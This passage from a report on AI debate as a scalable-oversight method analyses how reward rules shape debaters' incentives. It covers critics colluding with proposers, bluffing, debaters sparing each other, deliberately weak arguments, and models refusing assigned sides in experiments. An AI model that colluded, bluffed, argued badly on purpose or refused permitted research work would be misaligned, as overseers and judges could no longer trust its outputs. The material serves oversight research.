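A small example shows how the reward changes the critic's behaviour. Suppose that when the critic agrees, the judge rejects 5% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Let *s* be the chance that the judge rejects the answer when the critic objects. Under the May rule, the critic gets a reward of 1 when the verdict matches its opinion, so agreeing with a wrong answer gives an average reward of 0.60. Objecting to it gives a higher average reward only if *s* is above 60%.

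For the June proposal, suppose that every gain or penalty is one point and that the judge decides whether both models are wrong. Objecting then earns 2*s* − 1, and agreeing with a wrong answer earns −0.40. Objecting pays once *s* is above 30%. The same calculations for other rules give:

| What the critic is paid for | Objecting to a right answer pays if *s* is above | Objecting to a wrong answer pays if *s* is above |
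|---|---|---|
| Matching the verdict | 95% | 60% |
| The June proposal | 47.5% | 30% |
| Rejection of the answer | 5% | 40% |
| Matching the known truth | Never pays | Always pays |

Rewarding the critic for **matching the verdict** trains it to predict the judge. If an objection to a wrong answer would succeed half the time, the critic does better by agreeing with the answer. It then also has a reason to help the proposer persuade the judge, so both models can be rewarded for the same error.

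The June proposal halves both thresholds. The critic would now raise that objection to a wrong answer, but it would also object to a right answer if the objection had an even chance of fooling the judge. The proposer's incentives are also odd, because an undisputed right answer earns nothing, the same as an undisputed wrong answer that the judge accepts. The proposer does best when the critic objects and the objection fails.

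In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues **rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the answer**, whether or not the critic had agreed with it. Any objection that makes rejection more likely is therefore worth raising. In the example, this includes a dishonest objection to a right answer, even if it succeeds only 6% of the time. The trained critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

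Kenton and colleagues also tried debates that allowed draws, and these did no better than training a single model with the same judge. The runs were preliminary, so they are weak evidence against rewarding agreement, but they suggest that letting debaters avoid a contest does not by itself improve results.

Rewarding debaters for **matching the truth** removes the incentive to bluff, but someone has to know the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a fixed set of solutions to mathematics problems. The critic learned to label solutions accurately when rewarded for correct labels, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It could learn to recognise errors, but a stubborn or erratic judge made it hard to learn how to explain them.

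*MADA-RL* (2026) uses known answers in a different way, comparing a critic's own answer with those of a group of generator models. If the critic scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this part of its training signal is

$$2(\text{critic's score} - \text{generators' average accuracy}).$$

When 90% of the generators are right, a correct critic gets a reward of 0.2 and an incorrect one gets −1.8. When only 20% are right, the rewards are 1.6 and −0.4. The gap between right and wrong is 2 in both cases, but the reward is highest when the critic is right and most generators are wrong, so a critic that merely repeats a correct consensus gains little.

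None of this works directly on questions whose answers nobody knows, which are the ones debate is meant for. Designers could train a critic on questions with known answers and hope that its honesty carries over. They could also reward critics for objections that the judge can test, such as an input that makes a program fail, as Elasky and colleagues recommend. That would have rewarded the critic who pointed to *n* = 0, but only if the judge had run the program.

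### A player that reports probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, gives an answer and breaks her argument into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, reports how likely each claim is to be true, so he can express uncertainty instead of having to agree or disagree.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out the game roughly as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward that grows with the probability Bob gives her answer.
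2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for these claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. If Bob's new probabilities imply a different answer to the original question than his first estimate did, Alice wins points for having named the direction of the error, and loses points if she named the wrong one.
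5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats with higher stakes. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so the game stays zero-sum even though he doesn't have to defend an opposite answer. He protects himself by giving probabilities in which Alice can't find a predictable error.

Letting both debaters choose helps with obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither player can find. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors could take impractically long. Alice claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none contains a factor. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to choose the range where she is wrong, and he can only guess.

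In prover-estimator debate, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a 10% chance of being false. These probabilities are consistent with his view that the number isn't prime. If Alice picks a range that has no factor, Bob has given her claim a 90% chance of being true, so he is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims, his error in the next round is at most about 0.01, so she can't gain much by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

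Bob could defeat a good argument by doubting every part of it a little. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, meaning one where small errors in the parts cannot cause a large error in the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in each part changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. In the earlier example, where two thirds of published papers support a claim that needs a majority, ρ is 4, so errors of 5 percentage points in each part can shift the conclusion by at most 20 points. A proof that fails if any one of its steps fails can be much less stable, and the protocol may reject it even when it is correct.

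The main theorem implies that Alice answers almost all questions correctly at equilibrium if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every part of it. In this equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply. (A July 2026 revision corrected the theorem's definition of stability.) Unlike average rewards in the 2018 game, Alice's average payoff also shows whether training has worked, because it falls below a known threshold if she cannot support her answers.

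The protocol has practical difficulties. The bound on Bob's computation grows with $2^{3q}$, where *q* is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three claims and over a billion for ten. The guaranteed payoff for a right answer can also be tiny. With ρ at 4 and three levels of splitting, it is 1/256 on a scale where the last round can be worth a full point, so a learner would need many debates to distinguish it from noise.

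Li and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only on average across questions, and that Bob's best strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Their newer protocol, described earlier, removes both limitations, and they expect this to make training more stable. However, it makes Bob a challenger again.

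## Conceding during a debate, and payoffs that make it worthwhile

A debater that chose its own side may discover during the debate that it chose wrongly. If conceding scores the same as losing, the debater does better to hide the mistake, because it might still win. A designer who wants honest concessions therefore has to score them higher than losses, and the size of that difference also affects how debaters behave before they concede.

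### When conceding pays

Let a debater earn *W* for winning, *L* for losing and *C* for conceding, and let *p* be its chance of winning if it fights on. Fighting on earns $pW + (1-p)L$ on average, so conceding pays when

$$p < \frac{C-L}{W-L}.$$

If conceding scores the same as losing, *C* equals *L* and the threshold is zero, so even a tiny chance of winning is worth taking. With *W* = 1, *L* = −1 and *C* = −0.5, the threshold is 0.25. A debater with a 10% chance of winning would average −0.8 by continuing, so it concedes for −0.5. With a 40% chance, it would average −0.2, so it keeps arguing.

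These payoffs are still zero-sum if a debater who concedes gets −0.5 and its opponent gets +0.5. The opponent would then prefer that a losing debater not concede, because a verdict in its favour gives it +1. Giving the opponent the full +1 for a concession removes that problem, but the debaters then gain a combined 0.5 from every concession, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

The threshold applies to a debater's chance of convincing the judge, not its chance of being right. If a persuasive false answer beats the true one 80% of the time, the honest debater's *p* is 0.2 and it should concede, while the dishonest debater's is 0.8 and it should not. Rewarding concessions therefore can't correct a judge's biases, but it can shorten debates that the judge would probably have decided correctly and remove the bluffing at the end of them.

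### A cheaper exit makes bluffing cheaper

A debater deciding whether to lie would average 0 by telling the truth, since a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and two equally good honest debaters are equally likely to win. If it lies, it wins with probability *e*, the chance that the lie goes unnoticed. If the opponent exposes the lie, the debater can no longer win.

If conceding pays no more than losing, the lie earns $e - (1-e)$, which is positive only when *e* is above 1/2. If the exposed liar can concede for −0.5, the lie earns $e - 0.5(1-e)$, and breaks even at 1/3. Raising the reward for conceding moves both thresholds:

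| Reward for conceding | Conceding pays if the chance of winning is below | Lying pays if the chance of escaping notice is above |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 50% |
| −0.75 | 12.5% | 43% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 20% |
| 0 | 50% | 0% |

In the last row, a debater risks nothing by trying a lie first and conceding if the opponent spots it. The difficulty is that the same payoff sets both the reward for conceding and the punishment for lying and getting caught.

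### Scoring the debate turn by turn

The alignment researcher Abram Demski separates these two jobs in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. (Factored cognition means answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, and Demski wanted a case for debate that didn't depend on it.) His game goes as follows:

1. One debater opens with a proposal.
2. The debaters take turns to respond. The debate may stop at random after any turn, and it ends when neither has more to say.
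3. The judge assesses each new statement as if nobody will rebut it. A debater that seems to rebut the previous statement decisively earns +1, and its opponent loses 2. Conceding earns 0, and so does an unconvincing reply.

In Demski's example, a person who has found $100 asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and recommends doughnuts for the office. This convinces the judge, so the second AI earns 1 point and the first loses 2. The first then convinces the judge by pointing out that a friend could take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second AI concedes, and both finish on −1. The second AI lost points for its bad argument, but it lost no more by conceding.

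Since the scores accumulate, a debater that lied earlier faces the same choice at each new turn as one that has always been honest. If the judge gave only a final verdict, the liar could recover only by winning, so it would have to keep attacking every honest objection.

Demski assumes that every bad argument or objection has a flaw that someone can explain to the judge. Under this assumption, if both debaters are honest and the debate is likely to continue, a false rebuttal earns 1 point but soon loses 2.

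The penalty has to exceed the reward because a liar may get the last word. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the debate stops after each turn, and a 90% chance that the opponent rebuts a lie if it continues. The liar earns 1 straight away, and the opponent rebuts the lie with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With a penalty of 2, the lie is worth

$$1 - 2 \times 0.81 = -0.62,$$

so conceding for 0 is better. With a penalty of 1, it is worth 1 − 0.81 = +0.19, so a debater that has run out of honest replies should lie.

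Demski considered a penalty of 1, which would make each exchange zero-sum, but rejected it because a liar would at worst break even, and would gain from lying if the opponent was at all imperfect.

The larger penalty also falls on true statements, though, if the opponent can answer them with a convincing falsehood. The same calculation for three kinds of rebuttal gives:

| Statement | Chance that the opponent convincingly rebuts it, if the debate continues | Value with a penalty of 2 | Value with a penalty of 1 |
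|---|---|---|---|
| A lie | 90% | −0.62 | +0.19 |
| A true objection that is easy to distort | 60% | −0.08 | +0.46 |
| A true objection that is hard to distort | 20% | +0.64 | +0.82 |

In the middle row, the penalty that deters lying also deters an honest debater from arguing. The 90% chance of a rebuttal in the top row is optimistic for obfuscated arguments, which Li and colleagues note an opponent can't refute efficiently. If that chance drops below about 56%, lying is worthwhile even with a penalty of 2.

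Demski reaches a similar rule of thumb by comparing the risk of objecting with the benefit. A debater should object to a lie only if the objection is at least twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest reply to it. He says that for the rewards to reliably favour honesty, even the easiest lie would have to be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation.

### Would debaters spare each other?

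Vojtěch Kovařík, a co-author of the feature-debate model described earlier, had argued that debate needs a zero-sum payoff. Demski quotes his example of a debater that notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing out the flaw would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but carries a 10% risk of confusing the judge.

Suppose the debater has an even chance of winning if it stays silent. Raising the flaw has a 10% chance of confusing the judge, and otherwise the debater wins 55% of the time. If confusion counts as a draw worth 0, raising the flaw has an expected payoff of 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = +0.09, compared with 0 for silence. If the designer instead gives both debaters −1 for an inconclusive debate, the expected payoff falls to 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01, so the debater keeps quiet about a fatal flaw. Kovařík concludes from such cases that most departures from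 a zero-sum payoff will make debaters weigh exposing the opponent's faults against the total reward they share.

Demski's game has this property. Each successful rebuttal gives one debater 1 point and takes 2 from the other, so their combined score falls by 1, and it is highest if they never criticise each other. He accepts that the objection is relevant whenever the debaters aren't already honest. He says that if debaters can find a convincing reply to any statement, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2. A debater that doesn't trust its opponent would then be wise to concede at once to avoid further losses.

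Honest debaters concede at once too, because they have nothing to object to. An experimenter who sees a string of immediate concessions therefore can't tell whether the answers are good or the critics are afraid. (Short debates also leave less practice for learning to rebut lies.)

Demski thinks the worry about deliberate collusion treats training too much like a negotiation between people. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, an algorithm that rewards each move for its immediate result will learn to defect, no matter how much the players would gain by cooperating. His scoring suits this kind of training because a statement's reward depends only on the judge's reaction to it and on the next statement. But the risk of a false reply also affects immediate rewards, so short-sighted training does not help the honest debater in the middle row of the last table. Demski also accepts that a trained model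 might develop its own aims and collude to pursue them.

### Was the zero-sum payoff already enough?

In the comments on Demski's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether debate needed the new payoffs. He agreed that a losing debater in a zero-sum game won't concede, but argued that the debater can still lose. If every false argument has a rebuttal, and every true argument eventually reaches a point that nobody can rebut, an honest debater will win if the debate runs long enough, so honesty is an equilibrium under the ordinary rules.

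In the prime-counting debate from the opening section, Alice's stubbornness takes up some of the judge's time, but she still eventually has to claim that 49 is prime.

Demski worried about arguments that never reach such a point. He imagined a debater who claims that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6, and 3 is one more than 2. When the opponent challenges 2 + 3 = 6, the debater can defend it with another false sum, and so on forever. Each step follows correctly from the next, so the judge never finds the contradiction, and whoever speaks last may win. A liar who can force this has a 50% chance of winning instead of being certain to lose.

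Shah replied that rules can deal with this by making each debater attack the opponent's argument instead of only building its own, or by exploring both arguments in parallel, which doubles the work. An honest debater could then split 2 + 2 into sums small enough for the judge to check. Shah also accepted that his argument is limited when the number of rounds is fixed, because every question would then need a supporting argument short enough to finish in time, and presumably not every question has one.

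He then used the last-word problem to criticize Demski's payoffs. If false replies are always available, the first debater can open with a lie, and the second will concede, because they would gain 1 for an honest objection and then lose 2. In the zero-sum version, the second debater at least keeps talking. If every statement, true or false, has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, since nothing within the game distinguishes a true statement from a false one.

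Demski called this "really bad" for his proposal, and later added a note to the post saying that he doesn't "provide much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring". He could still hope that convincing lies, even if they exist, might be much harder to find in training than honest rebuttals, so that a debater that has learned to be honest never finds a lie worth telling. But in that case a dishonest debater couldn't keep arguing forever either, and the larger penalty would be mostly unnecessary. Shah's side of the argument seems stronger on this point, because the cases in which the −2 penalty is needed are mostly cases in which it also deters honest critics.

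*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) models a zero-sum debate, in which the two sides' chances of winning always add up to one. Debaters can present only genuine evidence, and they can always stay silent. Under one of the paper's rules, the judge announces a random ranking of all possible pieces of evidence and favours whoever presents the highest-ranked piece. If one side has 32 genuine examples and the other has 8, and each presents its best, the stronger side wins 80% of the time. The judge learns which side is stronger without either side admitting anything, but this works only when the better side has more evidence and the judge can check it.

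### Punishing lies separately

Another of Demski's arguments doesn't depend on the size of the penalty. He points out that in a zero-sum contest between two different answers, one debater has to argue for the worse one. If researchers had a tool that could detect lying from a model's internals, they couldn't use it to punish lies in such a contest, because they would be punishing one debater for doing what the game requires. In a game where both debaters can be honest and concede, they would be punishing only avoidable lies.

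For example, suppose the tool catches half of all lies and subtracts 1 point for each one it catches. A debater assigned the false side then loses 0.5 points on average whatever it argues, unless it refuses the assignment. In Demski's game, the lie that was worth +0.19 with a rebuttal penalty of 1 would now be worth −0.31, so the debater would concede instead. The designer wouldn't need to raise the rebuttal penalty, which would silence an honest debater whose objection is easy to distort.

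This argument supports letting debaters concede or agree more than it supports any particular payoff. Demski had assumed that debaters in the 2018 game would avoid giving the same answer, because neither could then win by having the better one. Shah pointed out that a debater would rather draw by giving the same answer than lose by giving a worse one, and Demski said he had missed this. So free-choice debate doesn't require a liar either, even though it is zero-sum.

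The advantage is easy to lose. Designers often want the judge to see at least two answers before either debater concedes, but Demski notes that requiring this may force the second debater to lie if the first answer is already very good.

### What a concession tells the judge

People may concede an argument because they think they were wrong or because they are tired of arguing. Economists have studied the difference with a version of the war of attrition, a contest that ends when one side quits and leaves both worse off the longer it lasts. *A Conversational War of Attrition* (Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar, 2017) describes two jurors who take turns proposing a verdict until they agree. Each has private evidence and loses something with every round of delay.

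One juror is a hawk, who minds acquitting the guilty more than convicting the innocent. His loss is 1 + β from a wrongful acquittal and 1 − β from a wrongful conviction, where β, between 0 and 1, measures his bias. He therefore wants a conviction whenever the probability of guilt is above (1 − β)/2. This threshold is 50% if he has no bias and 25% if β is 0.5. The other juror is a dove with the opposite bias.

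Jurors with stronger evidence hold out for longer, so each refusal to concede is a sign of stronger evidence. Suppose the hawk's evidence favours guilt by 3 to 1, and the dove's favours innocence by either 2 to 1 or 6 to 1. The combined evidence makes guilt 60% likely in the first case and 33% likely in the second. If a dove with the weaker evidence would have conceded by now, a dove who still insists must have the stronger evidence. An unbiased hawk then agrees that they should acquit, so he concedes because he has changed his mind.

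A hawk with a bias of 0.5 still wants a conviction at 33%, but getting one is worth only about 0.17 to him. If each round lowers his payoff by 0.1, he gains about 0.07 by insisting once more if the dove then concedes, and loses 0.2 if the dove doesn't and he has to concede a round later. So he should insist only if the dove is at least 75% likely to concede next. Otherwise he concedes, although he thinks the verdict is wrong.

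Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues call a juror ambivalent if he would rather lose to the strongest opponent who is about to concede, and intransigent if he would rather beat every opponent who is about to concede. An ambivalent juror concedes because he has been persuaded, while an intransigent one concedes only because he has run out of patience. Jurors are ambivalent when they have little bias and strongly dislike delay, and intransigent when they are strongly biased or don't mind delay much. Greater bias and greater patience also make debates longer, so a concession after a long debate is weaker evidence that the loser agrees.

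Bias can still improve the verdict. Late in an ambivalent debate, a more biased hawk pushes harder for conviction, the dove responds by pushing harder for acquittal, and wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both become rarer. In an intransigent debate, the dove instead pushes less hard, and wrongful convictions increase. If both jurors' biases grow by the same amount, both errors become rarer, because each juror has to show stronger evidence before the other gives in.

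A juror may also keep arguing for a verdict that he would reject if he had to decide alone, when delay does little harm and bias is small. Conceding would end the discussion, whereas another round lets him learn whether the other juror's evidence was weak. An unbiased juror stops doing this once a round of delay harms him more than half as much as a wrong verdict would.

Even the most biased of these jurors cares to some extent about getting the verdict right, whereas a debater rewarded only for winning doesn't. Such a debater resembles a partisan who would acquit someone he knew to be guilty. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues mostly set that case aside, but they expect such a partisan to be intransigent. If a debater of this kind concedes, the judge learns that it expects to lose. That is useful evidence about the truth only if the judge's verdicts are usually correct.

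The model also suggests another way to encourage concessions, which is to charge debaters for time. If one more round costs a debater *k* and leads to a verdict, conceding pays when

$$p < \frac{C-L+k}{W-L}.$$

With *C* = *L* = −1, *W* = 1 and a per-round penalty of *k* = 0.1, a debater should concede when its chance of winning is below 5%, even though conceding scores as a loss. Unlike a higher reward for conceding, the per-round penalty doesn't make bluffing less risky, because an exposed liar still loses a full point. But it also applies to honest debaters. One that needs five more rounds to explain a subtle error loses 0.5, so a liar can benefit from making its errors slow to explain. Michael and colleagues penalized the judge for extra rounds in their story debates, which saves time without giving the debaters this incentive.

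Speaking order also matters. *The Order of Move in a Conversational War of Attrition* compares versions of the jury model by computer. When the number of rounds is fixed, proposing last is an advantage if bias outweighs impatience, and proposing first is an advantage if the reverse is true. Most AI debates have a fixed number of rounds and debaters that care only about winning, so they are probably closer to the case where proposing last is an advantage, which fits Demski's worry about the last word.

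### Do models know when they are losing?

All of these rules assume that a debater can estimate its own chance of winning. The most direct evidence comes from Prasad and Nguyen's *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025). They ran 60 three-round debates between ten language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, with assigned sides on six policy motions. After each of its speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

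Since one side's gain is the other's loss, accurate estimates of the chances of winning should average 50%. The models' estimates averaged 72.9% at the start and 83.3% at the end. Hearing the opponent's case made the average debater more confident, when on average it should have made no difference. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up rating their chances at 75% or more.

Prasad and Nguyen then had models debate copies of themselves, which rules out the explanation that each believed it was the stronger debater:

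| Setting | Average estimate after the first speech | Average estimate after the last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies, told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| A prompt to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% |

Telling the models the odds removed most of their excess confidence, but perhaps only because they repeated the number. Knowing the odds can't help them tell which debates they are losing. Prompting them to think about the opponent's case is more promising for that, because it cut the rise in confidence during the debate to about 3 points, although the models still started out too confident.

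Errors of this size would eliminate almost all concessions. At the end of the debates between different models, the average estimate was 33 points too high. A debater that always added 33 points would put its chance at 33% even when it had none, so it would never concede at a threshold of 25%. To make it concede when its true chance was 25%, the designer would have to set the threshold at 58%, which means giving a payoff of about +0.17 for conceding. That is more than the expected payoff of an even contest, so by the earlier calculation a debater would lose nothing by bluffing.

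The assumption of a constant error is crude. Even if debaters overestimate their chances on average, some may know when they are beaten, and Prasad and Nguyen couldn't check individual estimates against reliable results. Their AI judges disagreed with one another, sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate, and favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models'.

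In more recent tests without an opponent, the errors remain but differ greatly between models. *Blind Spots*, published in October 2026, asked models to predict whether they would complete tasks in a computer terminal. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, every model lowered its estimate, but by less than its performance fell. If a debater's error were a steady 13 points, a designer could correct for it by setting the payoff for a concession at −0.24 instead of −0.5, but a lie would then be worthwhile with only a 19% chance of escaping notice.

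Such a correction works only if the model gives lower estimates when its chances are lower. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, but most were better than chance at predicting which ones. This is somewhat encouraging, because a steady bias is easier to correct than an uninformative estimate.

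It is less clear whether a model gets better at judging its chances of success as it works. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted 77% success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, though the difference wasn't always significant. A debater may similarly judge its own case poorly after defending it for three rounds. Asking the agents to look for bugs gave the most accurate estimates, much as asking debaters to consider the opponent's case made their confidence rise less.

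All four studies asked models to state their chances of winning, and none trained a debater with a reward for conceding. A trained debater wouldn't need to state its chances correctly. If conceding earned −0.5 in positions where continuing averaged −0.8, training could teach it to concede there, whatever chance of winning it would have stated. But it would first have to try conceding occasionally, and a model that expects to win nearly every debate may seldom do so.

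## Refusing an assigned side

Some models decline their assigned side before the debate starts, usually because they think the answer is false or because the topic is sensitive.

A designer can allow debaters to refuse an assigned side by telling them how to decline and what reward they will get for it. In most recorded refusals, however, the experimenter expected two opening speeches, received one speech and an apology from the other debater, and had no rule for what to do next.

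Two related behaviours are harder to spot than open refusal. A debater may argue badly on purpose, which looks the same in a transcript as a weak debater or a weak case. It may also argue for its opponent's answer without saying that it has switched sides. An experimenter can count open refusals and decide how to score them, but a deliberately weak speech goes to the judge as if it were the best case for that side.

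### The NYU code debates

In 2024, researchers at New York University abandoned a debate experiment, largely because their debaters would not defend false answers competently. The researchers had wanted to know whether debate still works when the debaters understand far more than the judge. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, judges with no programming experience saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the correct output. The researchers assigned the sides in both debates and consultancies.

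They ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo argued about easy functions. One function counted the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) below 12. The debater with the wrong count, ten even and two odd, claimed that even numbers were more likely to be palindromes. On its next turn, it called that claim incorrect and admitted that its own answer was implausible. In a debate about another function, a judge noticed one debater arguing for its opponent's answer and took this as a clear sign that the opponent was right.

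For the second pilot, the researchers switched to Claude 3 Opus, which refused whenever the prompt hinted at misleading the judge, so they deleted the hints. On easy functions, where the model usually knew the right output, it often refused or argued for the correct answer instead. Harder functions reduced the problem, but debaters with correct answers also made more mistakes. The researchers also had another copy of Claude 3 Opus alter a step-by-step record of the program's run to support the wrong output and gave it to the debater on the false side, but the arguments improved only slightly.

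Judges were right in 80% of debates in both pilots, and in 100% of consultancies in the first pilot and 90% in the second. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so the differences of two verdicts in the first pilot and one in the second don't show that consultancy is better. The researchers worried because a dishonest consultant should easily fool people who can't program, and these consultants almost never did. In the second pilot, judges gave the correct output an average probability of 88% when the consultant argued against it, and only 66% when the consultant argued for it. These averages imply that only two of the ten consultants argued for the false side. The researchers concluded that the test was not valid without a debater that could lie well, which they didn't have, and they did not count it against debate.

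### What honesty training does to the false side

Khan and colleagues had the same problem when preparing their story debates. Their models often conceded when defending a wrong answer, which they call a self-defeating bias and attribute to training that promotes honesty. Rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt caused concessions on another 3% of questions. On standard exam-style questions, no prompt change removed the bias. This is one reason they chose long stories and the most tempting wrong answer, since a long story usually contains quotations that seem to support such an answer.

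Honesty training may therefore make debate look better than it is. Some of the true side's advantage in these experiments could come from debaters being reluctant or unpractised liars rather than from lies being easy to refute. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would suit deceptive models. They also suspect that selecting persuasive arguments helped dishonest consultants most because it let the models explore deceptive approaches.

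The handicap may be smaller on questions of opinion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that models could defend positions they did not hold without special training in dishonesty. But defending the other side of a moral dilemma doesn't require a false statement of fact.

Developers can also teach a model that playing a role is not lying. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi mentions that Anthropic calls statements made while playing devil's advocate "performative assertions", and he also exempts them from his own strict rule against lying. A model trained on this distinction might accept a side if the prompt describes the job as advocacy, but refuse the same side if the job is described as misleading the judge.

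Models sometimes refuse a side because the topic is sensitive, which has nothing to do with honesty. In *InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small LLaMA model declined to argue that "We should abandon marriage", and a small Qwen model frequently refused sensitive topics. Such motions have no correct answer, so these refusals don't help show what is true. To prevent them, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on sample arguments that GPT-4o wrote on 100 topics. Versions of the small models already trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, seemed largely free of the problem.

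### How often newer models refuse

Refusal rates in 2026 range from almost none to almost all, depending on the request and its wording. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) asked ten models to write posts supporting made-up claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times out of 540, Claude Opus 5 refused 3 times, and the other eight models never refused.

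*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) found far more refusals when it asked four models to use dishonest debating tactics. They were told to deflect from a claim by changing the subject, attacking the person who made it, or pointing to someone else's wrongdoing. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 47% of the requests and GPT-5.5 refused 53%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused less than 1%.

Refusal rates depended heavily on how the request was worded. GPT-5.5 refused 33% of plain requests, 100% when the user mentioned running a political campaign, and none when the prompt cast it as a debate coach preparing examples for students. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 38%, 85% and 0.6% in the same three cases. An experimenter could use the coach wording to get an unwilling debater to argue, but between 89% and 99% of the answers given under that wording included the name of the fallacy being used. In a debate, that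 label would expose the debater as surely as a refusal would.

Kanke asked for fallacies rather than full debates, so the refusals probably overstate how often a model would refuse an ordinary assigned side. In 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues used a prompt that forbade conceding, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the false statement in all 100 of their pairs. Neither result shows whether a model that agrees to argue is doing its best.

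### Refusal as evidence

Imagine 100 debates between two copies of a model, half on easy questions and half on hard ones. When both copies argue, the judge is right in 85% of the easy debates and 55% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. Now suppose that the copy on the false side refuses in 40 debates, mostly easy ones where it knows the answer, and the copy on the true side refuses in 5 hard ones. If a debater refuses, the probability that its side is false is

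$$\frac{0.40}{0.40+0.05} \approx 89\%.$$

A judge who always rules against the refuser gets these results:

| Debates | Number | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, false side refuses | 35 | 35 |
| Hard, false side refuses | 5 | 5 |
| Hard, true side refuses | 5 | 0 |
| Easy, both sides argue | 15 | 12.75 |
| Hard, both sides argue | 40 | 22 |
| All | 100 | 74.75 |

Judge accuracy rises from 70% to about 75%, although no argument has improved. Khan and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the model gives up whenever it is on the false side. The judge is then always right, but the protocol is useless for questions the model can't answer. They recommend optimizing debaters for how often they win across both sides rather than for judge accuracy. A debater that gives up on every false side can't win more than half its debates.

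The 89% depends on the model refusing false sides eight times as often as true ones, and a judge can't assume that it does. In Kanke's tests, the four models together refused to deflect from true claims 27.1% of the time and from false claims 25.5% of the time. Helping someone dodge a true claim is roughly like defending the false side, so at these rates the probability that a refused side is false would be only 52%. A few refusals were informative. In eight replies, Claude said it wouldn't deflect from a claim because the claim was true.

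### Four ways to handle a refusal

The designer can count a refusal as a loss, drop the question, give the side to another model, or tell the judge about the refusal and ask for a verdict. In the example above, the choice alone moves the judge's measured accuracy by 12 points:

| What the designer does | Judge accuracy | What the rewards encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the refusal as a loss | 75% | Arguing anyway, even badly |
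| Drops the question | 63% | Arguing well, but only for sides the model accepts |
| Gives the side to an equally able model | 70% | Arguing for the refused side, in the other model |
| Tells the judge, who rules against the refuser | 75% | Arguing anyway, even badly |

If a refusal counts as a loss, it earns 0. Arguing for the false side wins 30% of the time in the example, so the model does better by arguing, whatever it believes. The nearest evidence from real training is in Kenton and colleagues (2026), where a critic earned less whenever it helped a solution get accepted. The critic often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely did so by late training. It was judging an answer rather than refusing a side, but it had the same incentive not to concede.

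A weak speech also earns more reward on average than a refusal, because it sometimes wins. Penalising refusals could therefore lead debaters to make half-hearted arguments instead, which nobody can count. When a debater does refuse, its opponent wins however badly it argued, and the reward reinforces whatever the opponent wrote.

Rewarding a refusal more than a loss would preserve honest refusals, but it has the same drawback as rewarding concessions, since the model could get the higher reward by refusing any side it expected to lose.

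Dropping the question avoids all this by giving neither debater a reward. The model then has no reason to stop refusing, and it practises the false side only when it is willing to, mostly on hard questions. Its opponent also gets less practice in refuting falsehoods. Measured accuracy falls to 63% because 35 of the 45 dropped debates were easy, which leaves a harder sample.

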